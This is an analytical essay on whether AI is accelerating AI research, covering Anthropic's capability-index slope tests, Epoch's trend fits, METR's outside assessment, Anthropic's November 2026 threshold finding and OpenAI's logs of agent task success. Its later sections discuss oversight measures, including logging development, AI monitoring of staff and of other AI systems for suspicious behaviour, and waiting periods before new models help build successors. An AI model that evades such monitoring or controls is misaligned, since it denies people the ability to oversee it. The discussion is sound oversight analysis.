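Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The earlier slope hardly changed, so almost all of the difference between the two ratios came from the later slope, which in the Opus 4.6 case covered only the two months between that model and Mythos Preview.

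A simplified calculation shows why a short second line is unstable. Suppose models had been improving by 15 points a year and the model at the breakpoint was exactly on that trend. The table gives the slope ratio for a straight line from that model to the newest one.

| Newest model's distance above the old trend | Breakpoint 2 months earlier | Breakpoint 6 months earlier | Breakpoint 12 months earlier |
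|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 points | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 points | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 7.5 points | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

When the line covers only two months, an error of 2.5 points in the newest score is enough to make a steady rate look like a doubling. Errors of that size are normal. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, extends about 3 points in each direction. An error of up to 3 points either way in the newest score could move a ratio of 3 to anywhere between 1.8 and 4.2. The rate also depends on the dates used. A gain of 7.5 points in two months is a rate of 45 points a year, but if the real gap between the models was three months, the rate is 30.

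An earlier breakpoint makes the ratio more stable, but it dilutes a recent acceleration with months of ordinary progress. If the pace had doubled two months ago, a line starting a year ago would give a ratio of only about 1.2. Anthropic could not know which breakpoint was right, so reporting the range was sensible.

Ho and colleagues had tested a similar method on simulated data, letting the computer choose the breakpoint. Under moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations without acceleration, and in up to 54 per cent under some conditions. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

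Anthropic ran its own checks by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by recalculating the index as of each past release to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable when groups were removed, but concludes elsewhere in the same document that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Both statements are consistent with a bend whose direction is fairly clear but whose size is uncertain.

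### Opus 4.7 on the old line

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that the new model was weaker, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic fitted a line through the eight models that had advanced its frontier up to Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above this line, within the error bars. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress at the earlier pace.

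This is evidence against the idea that all of Anthropic's models had begun improving faster. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi reads it as confirmation that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. On this view, Anthropic had made a one-time move to a larger kind of model, and its Opus models kept improving as before. Zvi adds that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than other models, which would make its date harder to compare with theirs.

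Scores on the public index fit this explanation. Mythos Preview isn't among them, but Fable 5, the public version of its successor, is.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Pace since the previous row, in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | 5 |
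| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 16 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 144 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, scores rose about 15 points a year, close to the long-term trend. Fable 5 then scored nearly 5 points higher than a model released 12 days earlier, although research had not sped up tenfold in that time.

Opus 4.7 came too soon after Mythos Preview to rule out that Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research. If the pace had doubled on the day Mythos Preview was announced, Opus 4.7 would have scored only 0.3 points higher. Staff had used Mythos Preview internally before then, but even eight weeks at double the pace would have added only about 2 points, which could easily fall within the error bars.

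The slope test also excluded Opus 4.7, because it didn't beat Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance its frontier either. Counting only models that advance the frontier makes a return to the old pace slow to detect after an unusually strong model. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace, its other models would not have matched Mythos Preview until September, and no new point could have lowered the slope ratio before then. Separate trend lines for each model size would have shown the slowdown much earlier.

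### Crediting the gain to people

Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI could plausibly have caused much of the faster progress. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had not had significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

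The interviews are better evidence than a productivity survey, since people probably remember where an important idea came from more reliably than they estimate how much time a tool saved. But a model can contribute without having the idea. It might write the code for an experiment or run 20 variations overnight, so that a researcher finds in March what would otherwise have taken until June. To detect this, an interviewer would have to ask how much later the advance would have come without AI. People can get such questions badly wrong. In METR's trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Dated records of who proposed each experiment, who ran it and which models were available would be harder to dispute.

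Anthropic could also measure how much of the 5.8-point gain came from the advances. It could train small models with and without them, using the same amount of computation, and compare the scores. The result might not carry over exactly to larger models, but the test would cost much less than training another Mythos.

Zvi's explanation requires a different check. Ho and colleagues describe ability as C = k × ln F + b, where F is training computation and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 on average from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. One unit on their scale is about 24 points on the public index, so multiplying computation by 2.7 adds about 4 points. A lead of 5.8 points would take about 4.3 times as much computation as the trend predicts, with a range of 3.4 to 7.6 times across the three families. This estimate is rough, because the LLaMA models are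 old and an AECI point may differ somewhat from an ECI point. But if Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on four times the expected computation, size alone could explain its lead. The company's account of the research advances would then be incomplete, though its conclusion that AI was not responsible could still be right.

Later models provide the clearest test of whether the gain was a one-off or the start of faster progress. If it was a one-off, new models of the same size should stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If the pace doubled in April, they would be 9.2 points above it after three months and 12.6 after six. The two predictions differ by 3.4 points at three months, which is about as large as the measurement error, and by 6.8 points at six months, which should be visible. But even a continuing acceleration wouldn't show that AI had caused it, because companies can also speed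 up by hiring people or buying chips.

Anthropic next argued that the slope measures past progress. The progress up to Mythos Preview came from work done with earlier models, so even if AI had caused the bend, those models would have been responsible. This is correct, but it's an odd reason for reassurance, because by the same reasoning no slope could ever count against the model under assessment. A developer relying on the slope would learn of a crossing at least one generation late. The argument would also be a reason to reassess Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which staff were using while they built Mythos Preview. Anthropic's threshold partly allows for the delay, because it also covers progress that the company expects.

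Anthropic said it would keep watching the trend, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold. The evidence available in April could not have settled whether the threshold had been met. A ratio that might be below 2, based mainly on one model, was a good reason to look for the cause of the bend, and Anthropic did so. But outsiders had to take most of its answer on trust.

### Epoch's search for an acceleration

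On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a more thorough study of the whole industry. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure based on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, in which y is the score and t is time.

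| Curve | Formula or construction | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with a single breakpoint if the data justify it | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
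| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch therefore used expanding-window validation, in which it fitted each curve to only the early data and measured how well the curve predicted later scores. It then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

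Three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate.

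On WeirdML, a single straight line worked best. This may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. Epoch warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, and that progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

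Epoch also dealt with an error that frequent small releases can cause. Suppose ability grows steadily by 12 points a year, and a company releases a model every six months. On average, its best released model is three months old and 3 points behind what the company can do. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average gap falls to half a point. The yearly average for its best released model then rises by 14.5 points instead of 12, about a fifth faster, although research hasn't sped up.

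To correct for this, Epoch drew straight lines between successive record-setting models and took a value from the line for each day. In the example, these lines would show a steady 12 points a year. Epoch also repeated the analysis with three other versions of the data. One included each record-setting model once, one included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one carried the best score forward each day until a new model beat it. Epoch averaged prediction errors both by release and by day, so that months with many releases would not dominate. The main conclusions held in all of these analyses.

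Epoch then checked whether dropping any single observation, or any continuous tenth of the daily data, would change which curve did best. Anthropic's April result could not have passed such a check, because the bend disappeared without Mythos Preview. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Epoch was studying a change that had begun about two years earlier and had data from many later models. A company deciding whether to strengthen its safeguards can't wait that long.

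Epoch also chose its curves knowing that reasoning models had arrived in 2024, whereas someone looking for the next acceleration won't know where to divide the data. Even in hindsight, the size of the 2024 change depends on the method. Ho and colleagues, fitting one frontier with one breakpoint, found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just under the doubling they had set as their criterion. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the increase at 90 per cent, and found a 40 per cent increase in METR's time horizon from October 2024. But fitting separate lines gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, a ratio of 2.3. A developer whose threshold was double the old pace could therefore have reported that it had been crossed or that it hadn't, depending on the method.

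The cause isn't settled either. Epoch notes that developers also began using more computation at run time and more reinforcement learning over the same few months, so "reasoning models" is partly a label for several changes. The April breakpoint came five months before the first reasoning model, so either the fitted date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

### Whether every point is the same size

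Comparing slopes makes sense only if a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 130. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, but they don't affect the ratio of the slopes. If Epoch doubled every score, both slopes would double. The shape of the curve is a more serious problem. The formula treats a rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50 to 73 per cent, which is an assumption. Other S-shaped curves might fit the scores about as well but put the models at different distances from each other.

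Critics of the index argue that benchmark scores are good evidence of which model is better but poor evidence of how much better. Rescaling the scores can change the shape of the trend while keeping every model in the same order. Suppose ability scores rise by 15 points a year. Replacing each score C with e^(C/20) would make both the scores and the yearly gains more than double every year. Steady progress would then look like rapid acceleration, even though the models were the same.

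The time horizon is a real example of such a change of scale. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their ability score, so steady progress on the index corresponds to exponential growth in hours. If the rate of progress on the index doubles, the horizon's doubling time halves. But the rate measured in hours doubles every few months even when progress on the index is steady. Whether progress has reached "twice the old rate" therefore depends on the scale used to measure it.

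The choice of benchmarks can also bend the scale. Researchers write new tests when models outgrow the old ones, and many of those written since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are best at. The index may therefore have begun to favour these models just as they arrived. METR's measure could have a similar flaw, because it joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate good models from weaker ones more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up where the two sets meet. The ECI and the time horizon would then share an error instead of confirming each other. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no bend, which fits this suspicion but also fits Epoch's explanation.

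A scale can reveal a change even if it lacks natural units. Mythos Preview departed from the straight line that eight successive Anthropic models had followed on the AECI. For an uneven scale to make steady progress look like a doubling in pace, points above the breakpoint would have to represent only half as much progress as those below it. Such a large distortion just where the new model appeared would be quite a coincidence, unless the tests had changed. Anthropic could check for such a distortion by using the same benchmarks for old and new models, and by repeating the calculation with differently shaped curves. This is worth checking because Mythos Preview scored beyond the range where Anthropic had many suitable tests.

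Some comparisons avoid the problem by measuring progress in time. Suppose a company's best model is two months ahead of the public frontier, meaning that public models take two months to reach its score. Six months later, the company's new best model is five months ahead. The company has covered nine months of the frontier's progress in six months, which is 1.5 times the frontier's pace. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order gives this answer. But the company has to wait for public models to catch up before it can measure its lead, and the method would miss an acceleration that all companies shared.

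Anthropic's threshold also refers to time, since it is met if two ordinary years of progress happen in one. This is only a limited help, because Anthropic must still estimate where two years at the old pace would have led. No model has reached that point at the old pace, so the estimate comes from extending the old line on the AECI, and the answer again depends on whether each point on the index represents the same amount of progress.

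## Anthropic's November 2026 finding: a threshold met that no model had met

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the company's threshold for automated AI research. A day later, it told investors that the company had met that threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers the speed of Anthropic's progress as well as the abilities of a single model, and Anthropic can meet it by expecting a speedup it has not yet observed. But outsiders can't see most of the forecasts behind the finding.

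### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic meets the threshold if a single model could replace all of its researchers or if the pace of progress doubles. Under the policy, which Zinner quotes, the pace has doubled if one year brings as much progress as "two years at baseline."

Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough. AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of it. Anthropic must also think the trend, if it continues, is likely to bring even greater acceleration. This last condition excludes a one-off speedup that is already fading, but requires another prediction.

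The baseline matters as much as the current pace in judging whether progress has doubled. In February, Anthropic wrote of compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By July, the baseline was the fastest progress it had seen, or would expect, without significant help from AI. Reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as other models on Epoch AI's public index, so if 2018–2024 had remained the baseline, Anthropic might have had to count the ordinary pace of 2025 as a doubling. The newer wording avoids this, but someone now has to decide when AI's help became significant, and there is no obvious date because that help grew gradually.

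### Estimates that stayed below two

In April, Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3, a spread caused mostly by one model. Later estimates covered more models and fell in a narrower range. The table's figure for Opus 5.5 comes from Zvi, and its figure for the smaller Haiku 5.5 comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Where the estimate appeared | Pace compared with before |
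|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report, covering the period to 15 July | Below 2 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| By 5 November | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The table is weak evidence that the pace was rising from month to month. The last three rows seem to climb steadily, but two of the four entries are only bounds, and a constant pace of 1.8 or 1.9 would fit all four reasonably well.

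The August entry leaves out the most detail. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (measures that should change before benchmark scores do) implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

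METR was right about this. Both 1.97 and 1.2 are "less than 2", but a reader would worry much more about 1.97. If the old pace was 15 index points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, while the error in a single model's score is about 3 points. No benchmark could have shown which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, and under the rule-out standard the company used for biological weapons, it would have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

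Anthropic also had to decide what had caused the speedup. According to Zinner, it was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration of 2025, but it believed that its AI models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" up to July. If so, AI replaced whatever had started the speedup as its cause while the pace stayed high. A company could therefore go from missing the threshold to meeting it without any change in the trend on a chart.

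In its review of the August report, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not, Zinner reports. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance at 35 per cent leans against a crossing but can still find it plausible. METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the facts than about how to describe a number so close to the threshold.

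### Models the public had not seen

METR's November estimate was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. The Indian Express reports that the model codenamed Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 in its August report and, according to The Next Web, had no plans to release it, so a developer that tested models only before release would never have tested it.

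The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small. At an old pace of 15 points a year, a factor of 1.7 gives a yearly gain of 25.5 points and a factor of 1.9 gives 28.5. The 3-point difference is about as large as the error in one model's score.

The new models matter more for what they show about the trend. In April, nobody could tell whether Mythos Preview was a one-time gain or the start of faster progress. The public models still fit a one-time gain, as Zvi observes, but the internal ones keep moving further from the earlier trend. The evidence that settled that question therefore came from models that people outside the company couldn't test.

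Adding unreleased models can also distort the measured pace of progress. Analysts often date a public model by its release, which may come months after its training ended, but they have to date an unreleased model by some other event. Suppose models appear to have gained 28.5 points in 12 months, but the newest one would have come out two months later if Anthropic had released it. Spread over 14 months, the same gain is about 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old pace instead of 1.9. Anyone who combines the two kinds of model needs to date them by the same event, such as the end of training.

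### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the company's pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

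Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and headcount, and data on how efficient its algorithms had become. METR could also see how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents and its forecasts for a future model. METR held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believes know the most at the company about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share.

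METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, was 1.9 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the METR team had some internal disagreements.

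The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this last estimate might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, in which case part of the acceleration is not real, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

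METR was less certain about what had caused the speedup, but it ruled out faster growth in training compute, which Anthropic increases every year. A rough calculation supports this. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated from older models, raising a year's progress from 15 points to 28.5 through compute alone would have required nearly 30 times as much compute as the old trend predicted. The real figure could differ a lot, but even a fraction of that increase would stand out in the company's records.

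Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could account for how long it had lasted. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It called this figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff said in interviews that AI mostly assisted their research and did little of it autonomously. METR gave little weight to the informal polls in which employees reported being 12 times as productive.

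The 80 per cent figure makes the threshold harder to apply than it first appears. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and if AI accounts for 80 per cent of that, its share is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving at 1.18 times its old pace. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. Whether Anthropic is close to the threshold depends on which of these comparisons counts:

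| Baseline | Baseline pace (old pace = 1) | Pace needed to double it | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's past progress | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Progress it would be making today without AI | 1.18 | 2.36 | 1.9 |

Anthropic's policy requires a doubling of both the fastest past pace and the pace it "would expect" without significant AI contributions. In October, Anthropic was well short of the threshold if the expected pace means today's pace without AI, but almost there if it means the pace the company would have predicted from earlier trends. People who accept all of METR's published numbers could therefore still disagree about how close Anthropic was.

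Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She relies on the public report and reads the policy as requiring overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Her view is about the autumn, so it doesn't contradict the researchers who doubted a crossing in July.

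METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look like an acceleration. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world impact grew.

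Readers can't weigh most of this for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe risks to investors. In the original filing of 26 October, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold.

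Zinner, who compared the filings, noticed that the last version also omits an earlier sentence: "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." Yet Anthropic's view of its current models had apparently not changed. It based the new filing's determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card, published the day before, that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

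Both statements can be true because a rate of progress is measured across a series of models. Testers can assess whether Mythos 5.2 by itself could replace Anthropic's researchers, and the company said the model did not seem close to doing so. Whether the pace has doubled depends on the whole series up to and including Mythos 5.2, including models that Anthropic hasn't released. The 10 November determination also covers models that the company expects to build.

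It makes more sense for a threshold on automated research to be met before any model meets it than for one on biological weapons, since a model that doesn't exist can't help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose sight of parts of its own development, which could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control." The safeguards in its policy therefore apply to the whole company. Besides logging critical development activity, Anthropic plans to have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. These measures take months to set up, which is a good reason to start before a particular model makes them urgent.

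The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and would continue to assess the data. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who follow AI safety had to learn of one of the policy's most important determinations from a document for investors.

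### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic argues for including expectations because much of the evidence, in the words of the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators." METR's 1.9, for example, is an average over roughly the year after October 2025, so it can lag behind the current pace. If the pace jumped to 1.9 times the old one at the start of that year and stayed there, Anthropic was still just below the threshold in October 2026. If the pace instead rose evenly from the old one, it had to end the year at 2.8 times the old pace to average 1.9. It would then have reached twice the old pace in spring 2026, while the average since October 2025 would not reach 2 until November.

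If the old pace was 15 points a year, these two histories never differ by more than about 3.4 index points, which is close to the error in one model's score, so they would be hard to tell apart from benchmarks alone. The right decisions are very different in the two cases, though, and a company that knows how its next model is turning out has a better chance of choosing correctly. METR's remark that some growth rates had recently risen further is a reason to take the steeper history seriously.

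Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models its forecast covered, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without a number and a date, nobody outside the company can later show that the forecast was wrong. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that the redactions prevented it from sharing.

Being able to rely on expectations also gives Anthropic a lot of freedom over when to determine that the threshold has been met. The policy already allowed this in August, when Anthropic considered it plausible that the pace exceeded a factor of 2 and believed that AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued, so the company could have made much the same determination then. It may have learned something important in the following three months, such as how well Models 3 and 4 performed. But it has not publicly explained what changed its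 mind, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence changed or the company read "expect" more strictly in August.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

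This is a strong argument for keeping research methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding a forecast such as "our best model will score 190 by March", because a competitor learns little from the number about how to reach that score. Even if Anthropic considers the number sensitive, it could give its forecasts to METR before training a model and let METR report afterwards how accurate they were. METR has already seen forecasts for one future model. A published record of accurate forecasts would give outsiders some reason to trust the next determination even if they can't see the evidence behind it.

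Zvi, who would have preferred fewer redactions, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. That would give the evidence to people who can act on it, but most of them would need expert help to interpret it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

### What Anthropic did next

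On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new safety measures it was taking. In the Mythos 5.2 card, the company also said it would soon publish more about overall trends in acceleration. The press does not appear to have covered any such report by early December.

Anthropic did announce new measures on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps the company was taking voluntarily. Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied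 with its progress by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment work, and planned to move more than 100 others.

The measure most relevant to automated research is a waiting period. Amodei writes that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier help develop future models, except in safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

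Fourteen days is short compared with how long such studies have taken so far. Anthropic has allowed about a month for a full capability assessment, and METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks. The longer period of 60 to 90 days would allow time for either, but it would slow research considerably. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training one or two months apart. At that rate, a model that had to wait that long would often have a successor before it was allowed to start work.

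Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. During the pause, outsiders get no new public models to add to the chart, but the company can still train and use models internally. The autumn acceleration showed up in those internal models. The public will therefore depend even more on Anthropic's reports and on evaluators with access to its data, some of whom have begun working inside the company.

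## OpenAI's research tasks: measuring ongoing work instead of releases

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, dated 18 November 2026, tracks how often AI agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. In October, agents finished 46 per cent of the tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. A monthly record like this can show improvement between releases. But researchers also change what they ask agents to do, which may explain part of the rise.

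### From work sessions to a success rate

OpenAI described its method in September, in a first report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It analysed sessions in which its research staff, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, used coding agents. An AI agent, called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find. It measured a task's length with an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people on most of the tasks it uses to calculate its time horizon.

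The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This standard is strict for long tasks, because people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

The September charts left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With 50 sessions, a success rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points. A rise from 23 to 46 per cent would be detectable even in samples that small, but the average gain was only about 3 points a month. To detect a gain of that size from one month to the next, OpenAI would need around 1,600 sessions in each month, even if the tasks stayed the same.

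Dropping uncertain outcomes also biases the measure towards work that is easy to check, a bias much like that of benchmarks. For example, if the classifier can't label a plan for an experiment as good or bad, the plan isn't counted.

### Uneven results

The success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October. The kind of work mattered more than its length. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

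| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

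The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) specifies that the 46 per cent is a share of the tasks researchers delegated. None of these figures is a share of all research work. If researchers delegated 30 per cent of their two-to-four-hour tasks, for example, agents would complete only about 14 per cent of all tasks of that length.

### A record that needs no release date

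Work logs provide data every month, whether or not the company releases anything. They cover unreleased models and changes that never get a version number, such as better prompts or a new tool. The checking tool in the earlier 20-step example would have raised logged success as soon as researchers began using it.

Measuring ongoing work also shows how people use the agents, which no test of a single model would. Between May and October, OpenAI's researchers went from running 0.5 eight-hour days of agent work per person per day to running 5.7. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once at peak times.

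Changes in the series are hard to explain because it includes so much. In August, for example, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. If such a restriction makes researchers return to a weaker model, logged success falls even though the best model is as capable as before.

### When the mix of tasks changes

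OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). People do seem to delegate bigger jobs as agents improve. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* looked at requests from December 2025 to May 2026. The share of users who asked for work that would take a person more than eight hours grew fastest, though from a low base.

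Sorting tasks by length helps, since longer requests move into another band. But two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose researchers delegate routine and hard tasks, all about three hours long:

| Kind of task | Share in March | Success in March | Share in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
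| All tasks | 100% | 42% | 100% | 42% |

Agents have improved by 20 points on both kinds of task, but overall success is still 42 per cent because the harder kind grew from 20 to 70 per cent of the tasks. The March figure was 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, and the October figure was 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30. With the March mix, the October figure would have been 62 per cent. A developer that tracked only overall success could miss a threshold crossing.

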